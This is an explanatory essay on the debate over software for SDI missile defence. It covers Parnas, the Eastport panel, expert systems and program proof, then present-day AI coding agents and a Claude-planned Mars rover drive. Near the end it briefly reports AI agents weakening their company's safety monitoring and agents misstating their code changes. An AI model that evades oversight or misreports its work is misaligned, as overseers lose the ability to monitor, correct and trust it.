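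The panel proposed a hierarchy modelled on a military chain of command. At the bottom would be "battle groups", each with several sensor and weapon satellites within a few hundred kilometres of one another. Suppose that one group is above a launch area when an attack begins:

1. Its satellites exchange detailed measurements of the missiles' positions, perhaps every ten milliseconds, and combine them into more accurate tracks.
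2. The group assigns its own interceptors to the missiles within reach.
3. It sends a condensed summary to the level above, which combines the summaries of many groups, perhaps once a second.
4. The command authority at the top receives an overall picture and decides which groups may fire.

This works because missiles move slowly compared with radio signals. A satellite can do nothing about a missile on the far side of the world, so it does not need that missile's exact position yet. By the time the missile comes within reach, the information will have had time to arrive. The groups would change members as the satellites orbited.

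With loose coordination, two satellites may shoot at the same missile. The panel estimated from a preliminary analysis and some simulations of the boost phase that satellites choosing targets with only their own sensor data would need about 20 per cent more shots than a perfectly coordinated defence. The Heritage Foundation later used this figure to argue that a defence with no coordination would need only 20 per cent more weapons, which is a broader claim than the panel made.

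The figure depends on how the satellites choose their targets. Suppose that 1,000 interceptors, which never miss, each pick one of 1,000 missiles at random. They will destroy about 632 missiles and waste about 368 shots on missiles that another interceptor also hits. If the defence then fires 368 interceptors at the 368 survivors in the same way, and repeats this until none are left, it will need about 1,580 shots, or 58 per cent extra. To get down to 20 per cent, the satellites must divide up the missiles better than chance would. This is plausible, since satellites in different places would have different missiles nearest to them, but it would need testing against a real pattern of launches.

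### Why independent parts would be easier to test

The Eastport Study Group compared its proposal with the testing of offensive missiles. Nobody had ever fired the whole American missile force, but people trusted it because a malfunction in one missile does not cause a malfunction in another. If a missile has been on target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to be on target in a war. Engineers could likewise test one battle group thoroughly and infer how a hundred would perform. They could even run tests in orbit, by feeding simulated data to real satellites and checking the software's orders.

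This inference does not hold for a tightly coordinated system. The panel gave the example of operating systems, which may seem perfect under a light load but fail under a heavier one, when delays and faults combine in ways the programmers did not foresee. Testing the parts one at a time would miss many of these failures.

Software differs from missiles, however, because a bug in a program is present in every copy, while a broken valve in one missile does not break the valves in the others. *RISKS-1.10* (Shore, McCarthy and Moore, 1985), the issue of the electronic digest in which McCarthy reported his letters to Congress, also contains Martin Moore's calculation of how much this could matter. Moore imagined 100 platforms and an event, such as a new Soviet method of hiding missiles, that has defeated one of them. If the event has a 70 per cent chance of defeating any other platform, there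 is only about an even chance that 30 or more will respond correctly. If it has a 90 per cent chance, there is about an even chance that 10 or more will. Moore did not know how common such shared failures would be, and nobody could have measured this before a war.

The panel proposed that different companies build different groups, with different hardware and software, so that an error in one would be less likely to appear in the others. It also asked for research on whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes, which would weaken this protection.

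Loose coordination also works better in the boost phase than in midcourse. In the boost phase, giving up close coordination means firing a few extra shots, but in midcourse close coordination may be worth much more. The panel thought the midcourse defence should predict where the warheads are heading and stop too many of them from reaching any one area. This requires information from a wide region, so small groups cannot do it alone. The panel considered the tactic valuable but admitted that it would be "difficult to test directly" and that engineers would have to rely on simulation. SDIO's adaptive preferential defence, which more than doubled the number of targets saved in the Office of Technology Assessment's example, depends on this kind of coordination.

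According to the Heritage Foundation, SDIO adopted the decentralised approach that the Eastport panel had recommended, and by 1989 it was studying Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own computer and almost complete autonomy. But the panel had not designed a complete system or shown that one would work. It had a "firm conviction" that testable architectures with good performance existed, but said no analytical method could establish whether the software for a given architecture was feasible. It therefore recommended building several prototypes, starting with about 25 person-years of work on each, and being ready to throw them away.

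### How much to expect from proof

The Eastport Study Group thought software researchers had perhaps worried too much about making programs flawless by mathematical means, and too little about making them useful despite their flaws. It still encouraged SDIO to use proof on very critical modules, and suggested the code that releases weapons and the code that keeps communications secure.

Weapons release is a good candidate for proof because its most important requirement is easy to state. A simple version might be that an interceptor receives an order to fire only if the command authority has released the interceptor's battle group and has not withdrawn the release. Because this requirement is about messages inside the system, the designers can decide whether it is what they want without knowing anything about Soviet decoys, and the code that enforces it could be short. A requirement to shoot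 at warheads and ignore decoys is useful only if the designers can describe the difference between them. Even for weapons release, the panel thought that keeping the module simple from the start mattered more than being able to prove it correct.

For the rest of the software, the panel preferred methods that would limit the damage from errors. A program could check its own results as it ran, for example by rejecting a physically impossible value or an attempt to add metres to grams. It could also report the uncertainty in its results. A count of 600 launches, give or take 4, would be a much better reason to activate the defence than a count of 600, give or take 400, which would suggest that the sensors disagreed. Since programmers make many of their errors while trying to save computing time, designers should use plenty of fast computers and simple, brute-force methods.

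McCarthy at first had higher hopes for proof. In a July draft, he wrote that if the programs turned out to be very demanding, "there is time to develop the necessary program verification techniques" while others developed the hardware. The panel warned SDIO against this kind of plan, saying it should not take on an arbitrarily difficult programming task and expect a research breakthrough "to happen in time to save the day". Parnas also doubted that proof could solve the problem, and he would have agreed with the panel on this point.

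McCarthy marked the passage for deletion, and it does not appear in the letter of 31 July. By September he expected only that computer-checked proofs would "probably play some role". He also wanted programmers to work out which bugs would be most serious, put most of their effort into avoiding those, and have many people examine the critical parts. This is close to the panel's advice, although McCarthy never asked SDIO to change the architecture to make the software easier.

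McCarthy and the panel also drew opposite lessons from the immaturity of computer science. McCarthy stressed that the field had no law against a reliable program of 10 million lines, and concluded that competent people should try to write one. The panel observed that the field also had no laws for predicting whether a large software project would succeed. Since nobody could calculate beforehand how much complexity would be too much, the panel wanted SDIO to choose the simplest software it could, even if that meant paying for more interceptors.

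## The critics' case that these techniques would make the software less trustworthy

Commander James Offutt of SDIO thought it was "probably true" that the programming techniques of 1985 would not produce reliable programs, according to *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, the New York Times story on Parnas's resignation (Mohr, 1985). But he said SDIO had asked Parnas and the other panel members to explore new techniques.

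Parnas had already sent Offutt separate essays on AI, automatic programming and program verification. He expected automatic programming and verification to help very little. He thought rule-based AI would do harm, because it would produce programs even less trustworthy than badly organised ordinary ones.

### Rules taken from people

Parnas distinguished AI-1, a class of problems, from AI-2, programming with rules of thumb, which let him praise some AI research while rejecting expert systems. He had seen "outstanding" work on AI-1 problems but found no methods in it unique to AI. The best researchers studied the physical and logical constraints of a problem and wrote a program to fit them, without imitating the way people say they solve it. A team that had built a good speech recogniser this way would have few methods to offer a team tracking missiles, so AI-1 was not a technology that SDIO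 could acquire and apply to the battle.

AI-2 did offer a general method, and Parnas called it "dangerous". His argument has four steps:

1. The builders collect rules by studying or questioning human experts, and these rules turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate.
2. The builders try the program and add a new rule whenever they find a case that the old rules do not handle.
3. A program that grows in this way usually behaves in ways that its builders understand poorly and cannot easily predict.
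4. Nobody knows when such a program will fail, so nobody should trust it with a task in which failure would be a disaster.

He did not explain why experts give faulty rules, but it is easy to see how they might. A specialist asked for a rule will tend to describe the ordinary cases and leave out exceptions that he would recognise on sight. Sensible rules from two specialists can also conflict, so that a program containing both has contradictory instructions. For example, one specialist might treat every doubtful object as a warhead because a missed warhead could destroy a city, while another might hold fire because interceptors are scarce.

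The toy program for telling warheads from decoys shows the trouble with adding exceptions. One rule accepts heavy objects with a warhead's infrared signature, and another rejects objects that slow down in dust. Suppose the dust rule takes precedence when the two conflict. In a test, a noisy reading makes the program reject a real warhead, so the builders add an exception that turns off the dust rule for heavy objects. The program now passes the test, but a bus could make a light decoy seem heavy by firing a small thruster to imitate the recoil of a heavy release. The exception would then stop the dust rule from rejecting that decoy, and the builders won't discover this unless they happen to test that kind of decoy. After several hundred such repairs, they may no longer remember which exceptions depend on which.

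Parnas based these claims mostly on his own experience. He wrote that whenever he had looked closely at a rule-based program, its rules handled a few obvious cases but failed in general. He said the program's developer would demonstrate the cases that worked and leave the others to future researchers. Parnas was an experienced engineer, but he did not name the programs he had examined or say how many there were.

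Parnas's last objection was specific to missile defence. Expert systems copied people who could already do the job, and he asked whether anyone could look at missiles in ballistic flight and reliably tell the warheads from the decoys. Without such people, the builders would have no one to supply the rules or to check the program's answers, as a doctor could check a diagnosis by MYCIN. The objection is weaker for some of the other jobs that Gozzo's interviewees had in mind, such as diagnosing faults in satellites, because those jobs had human experts.

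The Office of Technology Assessment came to much the same view three years later, using Parnas's definitions. It expected AI-2 to produce several systems that worked well in limited applications, where the rules were few, well known and consistent with one another. It did not expect similar success in a space battle against an opponent who might use unforeseen tactics.

### Benefits and upkeep of XCON

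Parnas discussed only one expert system, XCON (also called R1), which configured VAX computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. He complained that every discussion of successful expert systems cited it. He had read a paper reporting that it had become a "maintenance nightmare", badly structured and hard to change. He also doubted that the job needed rules of thumb, since a VAX consisted of well-understood parts. He believed that good software engineers could replace XCON with a better program.

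McDermott (1981), who created XCON, reports in *R1* that it determined what to add or substitute to make a customer's order complete and consistent. It then drew diagrams showing how the components, about 90 in a typical system, fitted together. Digital's factories had used it regularly since January 1980.

Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes the work of keeping XCON running. Polit worked in one of Digital's AI groups and had every reason to present the program as a success. McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie-Mellon University delivered it in 1980 with about 750 rules. It could handle many orders, but Digital had to correct and extend it before the factories could depend on it. Most of the engineers who took it over knew little about AI, and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie-Mellon before they could maintain it themselves, and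 by then it had about 1,000 rules.

By the time of Polit's account, XCON had 2,500 rules. It configured every VAX-11 that Digital made in the United States, and Polit considered it far better than the original. Engineers had to keep changing it as Digital introduced new options. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and that one without regular updates would soon be obsolete. When Digital acquired a related system for its sales staff, XCON's maintainers had no time to maintain it. The company set up a training programme for maintainers, with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

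This account supports Parnas on the difficulty of maintenance but not on its consequences. XCON more than tripled in size and became more useful, so adding rules does not necessarily ruin a program. Some of the difficulty came from putting untrained people in charge of XCON. Polit says that many attempts to automate the job had failed before McDermott's succeeded. Better engineers might still have done it with an ordinary program, but Parnas did not say how.

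XCON's later record is also mixed. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, reports that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. The page also reports that XCON had the usual weaknesses of simple rule-based programs and needed expensive rewriting to restore it to working order.

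If XCON was 95 to 98 percent accurate across all 80,000 orders, it got between 1,600 and 4,000 of them wrong. Digital could correct a faulty order, and the maintainers could learn from each mistake which rule was missing. A program that sorted 10,000 warheads with the same accuracy would mistake 200 to 500 of them for decoys. Only a defence with modest aims could tolerate that, and the maintainers would have no earlier battles to learn from.

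### How many cases a tester would face

A few of Gozzo's interviewees had said that nobody could test a large expert system, because its rules could combine in too many ways. The number grows very quickly. Suppose that a program's decision depends on 40 conditions, each of which is either true or false: whether the bus recoiled, whether the object slowed down, whether a particular sensor is working, and so on. The number of possible combinations is

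2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776,

or about 1.1 trillion. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 35 years. With one more condition it would take 70.

Joining two programs has the same effect. As the Office of Technology Assessment points out, if one component has *N* possible states and another has *M*, the combination has *N* × *M*. Two separate programs with 20 conditions each would take less than 18 minutes apiece to test completely, but a combined program with 40 conditions would take 35 years.

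A program can be trustworthy even if it has too many possible inputs to test them all. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a calculation by the computer scientist John Shore that testing every possible addition on an eight-digit calculator, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years. People still have good reason to trust calculators, because a calculator can add column by column, as people do on paper. Each column has two digits and possibly a carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. If all eight columns use the same circuit, an engineer can test the 200 cases, check that the carries go to the right place, and be confident about the additions that were not tested. Parnas gave the same explanation for the reliability of computer hardware, which contains many copies of small parts that engineers can test completely. Software rarely has this kind of repetition.

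Rules can still be tested exhaustively if their conditions divide into separate groups. Suppose that the 40 conditions fall into four groups of ten, and that no rule uses conditions from more than one group. Each group has 1,024 combinations, so 4,096 tests cover them all and take about four seconds. If each group then passes a single yes or no to a final decision, there are 16 more cases to test. But an exception such as "ignore the dust rule for heavy objects" can connect two groups, which together have more than a million combinations.

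People can check a program's rules one step at a time if its job divides into steps and each step leaves only a few distinct situations for the next. XCON seems to have benefited from this kind of structure. McDermott wrote that its rules contained enough knowledge of the task to determine what to do at each step, so it needed little search. Managing a missile battle divides less neatly into steps. Tracking, sorting and assigning interceptors would all go on at once, and a mistake in any of them would affect the others.

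An ordinary program with 40 conditions has as many combinations of them as an expert system with the same number, and it can also become hard to understand as people repair it. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that programmers had substantially rewritten the Naval Tactical Data System at least five times since the early 1960s. It also describes a point in a large system's life when each change, on average, introduces more errors than it removes.

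If each repair introduces *p* new errors on average, removing *N* errors takes *N*/(1 − *p*) repairs. Adams reports estimates that a repair has between a 5 and a 50 per cent chance of introducing an error, so removing 100 errors would take between about 105 and 200 repairs. If *p* reaches 1, the repairs never end. Parnas's complaint about AI-2 can be read as saying that *p* is higher for rule-based programs, because the person who adds a rule cannot see everything it affects. This is plausible, but he gave no measurements, and the growth of XCON suggests that *p* stayed below 1 for several years.

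### Automatic programming and the errors it moves

Parnas began his essay on automatic programming with the subject's history. The oldest paper he knew of was by Saul Gorn, who worked at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in the 1940s. Programmers then punched the holes in a paper tape themselves. Gorn's "automatic" system would let them type a short code such as CLA and have the computer punch the holes. Later, people used the term for languages such as FORTRAN and ALGOL, which let a programmer write something closer to algebra and have the computer translate it. Parnas concluded that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers already had.

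A programmer could give the machine an algorithm, meaning the steps to follow, or describe only the result and leave the machine to find the steps. Parnas thought that describing an algorithm would change little, because it is already programming. When the machine had to find the steps, he wrote, the programs it produced were usually "woefully inefficient", and so unsuitable for a system with limited computers and hard deadlines.

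Assigning interceptors to missiles shows the difficulty. A programmer might describe the desired result as "Give each missile one interceptor, in whichever way is likely to destroy the most missiles." A machine that follows this literally will try every assignment. With 10 missiles and 10 interceptors there are about 3.6 million assignments, which is manageable. With 20 of each there are about 2.4 billion billion, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need 77 years. Much faster methods exist, but either the programmer or the machine has to choose one, and if the programmer includes the method in the description, he or she is writing a program.

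Parnas did not discuss the arrangement that Green and colleagues had proposed in 1983, in which a person chooses an efficient method and the machine rewrites the program to use it without altering the program's meaning. Keeping a skilled person involved at every important step avoids the choice between programming as before and accepting slow code, but it also makes the arrangement much less automatic than its name suggests.

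Parnas agreed that the first higher-level languages had produced very large gains in productivity, and that better languages had made programs more reliable by reducing the detail a programmer had to handle. He did not expect another gain of that size because he thought existing languages were "not that bad". His historical argument shows that automatic programming continued an old trend, but not that the trend was nearly over.

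Parnas's remaining objection applies however good the automatic programmer is. He had found that people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs, and an automatic programmer will reproduce those mistakes. If the specification for a launch detector overlooks fast rockets, for example, the finished program will overlook them too. He argued that nobody had the information to write a trustworthy specification for SDI, and that automatic programming was "no help at all" in that situation.

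The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that a system that could write programs directly from requirements was well beyond the state of the art. It also pointed out that programming tools are complicated programs themselves, with the usual problems. A fault in an automatic programmer could put the same error into everything it produced. Mistakes in specifications are also expensive to fix if they are found late. The agency quoted an estimate that an error typically costs 100 times more to correct once a system is in service than while its makers are still deciding what it should do.

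### What a proof would have been worth

Parnas gave six reasons why proof could not make the battle management software trustworthy. The simplest was the software's size. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines, and a program of 10 million lines would be at least 20,000 times as long. Programs that checked or found proofs had similar limits.

The programs people had proved correct did easily defined mathematical tasks and avoided "side effects", in which one part of a program changes data that another part uses. Practical programs routinely rely on side effects. Parnas gave the example of a program that models the Earth's gravity field, which a missile defence would need to predict where objects were going. It was longer than the proved programs and harder to specify exactly, and he knew of no such program that had been proved correct.

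Parnas's third reason was that proofs can be wrong, and mathematicians had published many faulty ones. He thought a proof was reliable when it was short, polished and carefully read. He expected any proof about SDI's software to be long and complicated, and to be read only by its author. McCarthy wanted computers to check the proofs, which would deal with the lack of readers but not with the size of the programs.

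Concurrency, in which several processes run at the same time, was another difficulty. Two processes might share a record of how many interceptors a satellite has left. If the record shows one, both processes could read it, assign the interceptor to different missiles, and change the record to zero. Each process would have worked correctly on its own, but the same interceptor would now be assigned to two missiles. To rule this out, a proof has to cover every order in which the steps could occur. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three can do so in about 5.5 trillion.

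Parnas wrote that the most practical proof methods were for programs that do one thing at a time. Researchers had recently made progress with processes that communicate only by sending messages, but processes that share memory were harder to verify. This difference gives some support to the Eastport Study Group's preference for loosely connected battle groups, which would exchange summaries instead of working from one shared set of data.

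The fifth reason was that the software had to keep working after the enemy had destroyed some of its computers and sensors. In 20 years, Parnas had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would get the right answer despite a hardware failure, and it made "extremely unrealistic assumptions". Even ordinary protection against failure could introduce new faults. The Office of Technology Assessment describes how the space shuttle carried four identical computers that voted on critical calculations, and a fifth with different software as a backup. Before an early launch, a fault in this protection stopped the backup from synchronising with the other four and delayed the launch by a day.

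The last reason was that SDI had no trustworthy specification against which to prove the program correct. Parnas wrote of a proof for even a small part of the software, "I do not know what such a proof would mean if I had it."

Here he overstated his case. The Eastport Study Group had suggested a proof about the code that releases weapons, and such a proof would have a clear meaning whatever Soviet decoys looked like. Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, took a more moderate position in his essay "No Silver Bullet", which the Office of Technology Assessment quotes at length. Brooks called program verification a very powerful concept and expected it to be important for the core of secure operating systems.

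Brooks did not expect program verification to transform programming. It took so much work that only a few substantial programs had been verified, and the proofs themselves could contain mistakes. Even a perfect proof would show only that a program met its specification, and Brooks thought the hardest part of the job was arriving at a complete and consistent one. In his view, building a program consisted largely of debugging its specification.

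By 1988 there was some evidence that careful reasoning could be used on larger programs than Parnas had seen. The Office of Technology Assessment describes IBM's Cleanroom method, in which programmers used mathematical arguments to verify their code and were not allowed to test it themselves. A separate group then tested the program with statistically chosen inputs to estimate how often it would fail. The largest of three Cleanroom projects had 45,000 lines, which is 90 times Parnas's 500 but less than half of one per cent of 10 million. The failure estimate would also be valid only if the test inputs resembled the real ones.

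### Doubting the tools without doubting the project

Brooks was sceptical of all these techniques but still thought that the SDI software was feasible, and his advice was to "build a little, test a little, and learn a lot". Adams quotes him telling a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why the United States could not build such a system with existing software engineering. According to Adams, Brooks had once supported Parnas's ideas but changed sides after testifying.

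Brooks also asked how good the software had to be. Adams illustrates the problem with an attack by 10,000 missiles, in which a defence that was 99.9 per cent effective would still let 10 through. Parnas answered that the software would be good enough only if people knew its quality with high confidence and knew that it would not fail catastrophically. By that standard, a program with few errors would still be inadequate if nobody could tell how few it had.

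Some of the argument was about motives. Jacky wrote about the software problem in The Atlantic in June 1985, before Parnas's resignation became public. In a 1987 book chapter on DARPA's Strategic Computing Program, he discussed the "wide-eyed claims" people were making for AI and criticised computer scientists who made excuses for the programme. Parnas complained that every member of the SDIO computing panel stood to profit if the work continued. McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI.

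Such suspicions justify examining claims carefully, but they cannot settle whether a technique works. The computing panel, whose members received $1,000 a day according to Mohr, later reported that AI, automatic programming and verification would not be enough to rescue a badly designed system. A more favorable conclusion would have been more likely to bring in money for research on these techniques.

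SDIO's own spending also suggests that it was not relying on these techniques. The Office of Technology Assessment examined about $276 million that the battle management programme had spent, committed or expected to commit soon as of June 1987. Roughly $78 million was for simulation. Software verification received $4.6 million and the development of new software engineering methods $2.5 million, together less than 3 per cent of the total. The Office found this worrying. It also cited research showing that new software ideas typically took 18 years to move from the laboratory into common use. At that rate, an idea from 1985 would have become common practice in about 2003, roughly a decade after the planned decision on whether to deploy.

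The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that no foreseeable software engineering technology would make the software much more dependable. It saw a significant probability that a software error would cause a catastrophic failure in the first battle. Its assessment was not entirely independent of Parnas, because he sat on its advisory panel and the agency quotes him often. But Charles Seitz, who had argued against him at MIT, was also on the panel, and the agency took sole responsibility for its conclusions.

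### Fiala's reply

Fiala, the Rockwell engineer who thought AI could supply about a third of SDI's software, answered that the country could start with an early, simpler system and let its software mature. He was accepting one of the critics' main points, that large programs become reliable through use and correction, and trying to have the software used and corrected before a war.

The Office of Technology Assessment reports that some developers were unsure whether the battle management software could be built but thought it worth trying in phases. They would start with what engineers understood best, test each phase realistically before building the next, and give up if the system did not prove trustworthy. Keeping other options open in case of failure could be expensive.

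Missile defence already had a history of gradual improvement. The Office of Technology Assessment traces it from the gun directors of the Second World War, one of which eventually achieved a 90 per cent success rate against German V-1 flying bombs, through the Nike missiles to SAFEGUARD, the American missile defence of the 1970s. But these systems defended against aircraft and against missiles near the end of their flight. Nobody had experience of attacking missiles in the boost phase, and SDIO wanted the first phase of its defence to include orbiting interceptors that would do this. Fiala's argument would have been stronger for a first phase with only ground-based defences.

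Peacetime operation would improve some parts of the software more than others. Satellites would watch real rocket launches every year, so programmers could correct false alarms, lost tracks and broken communications. AT&T engineers, in a letter to Congress that the Office of Technology Assessment quotes, said that new telephone software had about one error per thousand lines when it entered service, even after extensive testing. Fiala assumed 3 million lines of operational code, which at that rate would start with about 3,000 errors. Years of routine use would uncover many of them, but not the ones that appeared only when thousands of missiles arrived together or when the enemy used a decoy for the first time.

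The software would also have to go unchanged for long enough to mature. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that the Soviet Union would partly control how often the software changed, because each new missile or countermeasure might require a response. The agency would accept phased development if SDIO settled the final architecture and performance requirements before programming began. That condition is hard to reconcile with Fiala's reply, because the purpose of starting with a simpler system is to learn things that nobody knows yet.

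### Limits of the tools and limits of the task

Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect the next 20 years of research to change that. Some of his premises describe the tools of 1985 and could become false even if the problem stayed the same, while others concern the battle itself.

| Premise | Mainly about | What could change it |
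|---|---|---|
| Rules collected from experts have gaps and contradictions | Tools | A way of building AI that does not depend on experts' rules |
| Nobody can predict a program that grows by exceptions | Tools | Rules in separate groups, or a method that shows what a change affects |
| No human expert can reliably tell warheads from decoys | Task | Good evidence about the enemy's actual decoys |
| Programs made from a description of the result are too slow | Tools | Machines that find efficient methods |
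| People can prove only small, tidy programs correct | Tools | More powerful provers |
| Nobody will read a very long proof carefully | Tools | Mechanical checking of every step |
| Proofs cannot cope with concurrency and damage | Both | Better methods, and knowledge of what damage to expect |
| Nobody can write a specification worth trusting | Task | Knowledge of how the enemy would attack |

Better mathematics would solve only part of the problem of damage. It could let engineers prove that a system will survive the loss of any ten satellites out of a hundred, but they could not use it to predict whether the enemy will destroy ten or fifty, or will instead leave the satellites intact and feed them false data.

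The opacity could come from the AI technique or from the job itself. Parnas attributed it to the way people built rule-based programs, and a different kind of AI might avoid their many exceptions. But a program that handles many interacting events may be hard to predict however it is built, because the events can combine in so many ways. Good structure can reduce the number of combinations only where the parts of the job are separate.

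The premises also support different conclusions. The charge that AI would make the software less trustworthy depends almost entirely on how AI-2 programs were built in 1985, so a better way of building them could make it wrong. The claim that proof and automatic programming could not make the whole system trustworthy depends only on the last premise in the table. It would hold even if the prover and the automatic programmer were perfect, because both start from a specification that somebody else has to get right.

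## The present case that AI can write safety-critical code, including its own

Several of Parnas's doubts about the tools of 1985 do not apply to a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human help. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text and existing programs instead of questioning experts and writing down their rules. It also takes requests in ordinary English, which Green and colleagues expressly left out of their 15-year plan.

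The strongest present case is that agents could take months instead of years to write the 10 million lines of code that the Fletcher study expected, along with the tests and simulators. They could rewrite any part that a new enemy missile made obsolete. They could also produce much of the evidence that certification authorities ask for, even mathematical proofs. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) describes an agent that proves C programs correct without human effort. Most of the support for this case comes from ordinary software rather than software whose failure could kill people.

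### From a request to a finished program

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, describe an agent that divides a goal into smaller tasks, writes code, creates and runs tests, fixes the bugs it finds and prepares the result for review. According to *AI Agentic Programming* (2025), a survey of the field, agents differ from earlier code generators in running their code and using the results to decide what to do next. Suppose that an engineer asks for a program that reports a launch when a region is bright on three scans in a row:

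1. The agent reads the request and the existing software, and plans to keep a running count of bright scans for each region.
2. It writes the code and two tests. The first test supplies three bright scans and expects a report. The second supplies two bright scans, a dark one and another bright one, and expects no report.
3. It runs the tests. The second one fails, because the code does not return the count to zero after a dark scan.
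4. It reads the error message, adds the missing line and runs both tests again.
5. Once they pass, it submits a "pull request", a proposal to merge the change into the project, which people or other programs can review first.

The assistant that Green and colleagues planned could have produced the same running count by applying a transformation that somebody had already proved to preserve the program's meaning. A coding agent's translation has no such guarantee. The model generates code that is likely to suit the request, and the tests reveal a mistake only if one of them triggers it.

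Ordinary English also leaves questions open. The engineer did not specify whether the program should restart its count or keep it when jamming makes a satellite miss a scan. Someone writing a formal specification would probably have noticed the question, because the language requires a value for every scan. An agent may ask the engineer, but it may also pick an answer itself, and the engineer will then find out only by reading the code or testing that case. If the agent chose to restart the count, an enemy could prevent every report by jamming one scan in three.

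AI agents have background knowledge that the tools of the 1980s lacked. An agent might point out, without being asked, that a fast rocket can leave a region before the third scan.

Agents have also largely removed Parnas's objection that programs made from a description of the result are too slow. An agent can write a program that assigns interceptors to missiles by a standard method learned from existing programs, rather than by trying every possible assignment. One such method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best assignment in a number of steps roughly proportional to the cube of the number of missiles, or about 8,000 for 20 missiles.

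The agents are less dependable at another job in the 1983 plan, recording what they did and why. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research showing that the agents' descriptions of their changes occasionally misstate what the code does. A maintenance programmer who relied on such a description could make the same kind of mistake as a programmer with no record.

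### How much code AI writes

Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that its Claude models had written more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief Chinese news report. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Boehm and colleagues predicted in 1999 that better tools might reduce the effort of a missile software project by a factor of about 7.5. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 45 times as much code may represent much less than 45 times as much useful work.

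Anthropic sells coding agents and probably uses them more than most companies do. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites statements from Google and Microsoft in 2025 that AI was writing over 20 per cent of their new code. Nobody has a reliable total for public projects. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories, which store a project's code and its history. By April 2026 they could attribute over 320,000 recorded changes a month to agents. The true number is higher, because many agents leave no trace. In an earlier snapshot, the common method of searching only for Claude's own account would have found 3 per cent of the changes they traced to Anthropic's coding agent.

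The size of the battle management software now looks less daunting. Liu and colleagues describe a public project in which Claude took a few weeks to add nearly 500,000 lines to a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. The Fletcher study's estimate for the battle management software was about twenty times that. But a compiler for the C language suits an agent unusually well. The language has a published standard, which a missile attack lacks, and the agent can compile thousands of existing programs to see whether they still work.

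Most of this code is also for software that its owners can repair while people are using it. If a website fails, its programmers can restore yesterday's version within minutes. The figures therefore show that agents can produce very large amounts of software that companies find useful, but they are little evidence of whether agents can write code that must work the first time.

### The software that trains and monitors the models

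LeMagIT, in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), described the same disclosure as Claude writing 90 per cent of its own code. A language model consists mainly of billions of numbers that a training program adjusts, so Claude's "own code" is the software around the model, which prepares the training data, runs the training, tests the result and monitors agents at work. 金融界 lists data processing, model evaluation and safety audits among the tasks in which Claude now takes part.

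By Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from almost none in February. The Associated Press report *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was involved in about 90 per cent of the work, often under close human direction. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company. Anthropic acknowledged that models which speed up their own development could become harder for people to understand or control.

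Monitoring software is safety-critical because a monitor that overlooks a misbehaving agent gives no sign that it has failed. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

A missile defence project would have similar reasons to let agents write the tests as well as the program, since the test code alone might run to 10 million lines. An agent could write all of it quickly, but a wrong assumption about decoys might then appear in both the program and its tests.

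### Checking a drive on Mars

Some of the best-documented uses of AI where mistakes have serious consequences are in spaceflight. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres across Mars on routes that Claude had planned. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so drivers on Earth cannot steer the rover in real time. They have to send a complete plan and learn the result afterwards.

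NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and laid out a path of waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude then wrote the commands in a language made for Mars rovers, built the path from ten-metre segments, and revised its own work.

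NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) checked the plan by running the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verifying more than 500,000 variables. Its engineers also reviewed the route and changed it slightly. They had ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, that showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly. JPL describes the route as made without human route planners, but by Anthropic's account the rover's drivers improved it before sending it.

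This drive resembles the SDI problem in that nobody could correct the plan while the rover was carrying it out. But the rocks on Mars stay where they are, and cameras had photographed them beforehand. JPL uses its simulator every day and can compare the simulator's predictions with what the rover does. Perseverance can also steer itself around obstacles between waypoints. If all of this had failed, NASA could have lost a rover, as it did after Spirit got stuck in sand in 2009, but nobody would have died. Claude also wrote only a driving plan, which the rover's existing flight software carried out.

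*ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) reports that AI ran equipment instead of writing software for it. Aboard the International Space Station, a small language model supervised an automatic temperature controller. At first the model answered too slowly for the rapid heating and cooling in low orbit. After Mousist matched the model's timing to the length of an orbit, the system did better than the baseline.

### What aircraft software has to show

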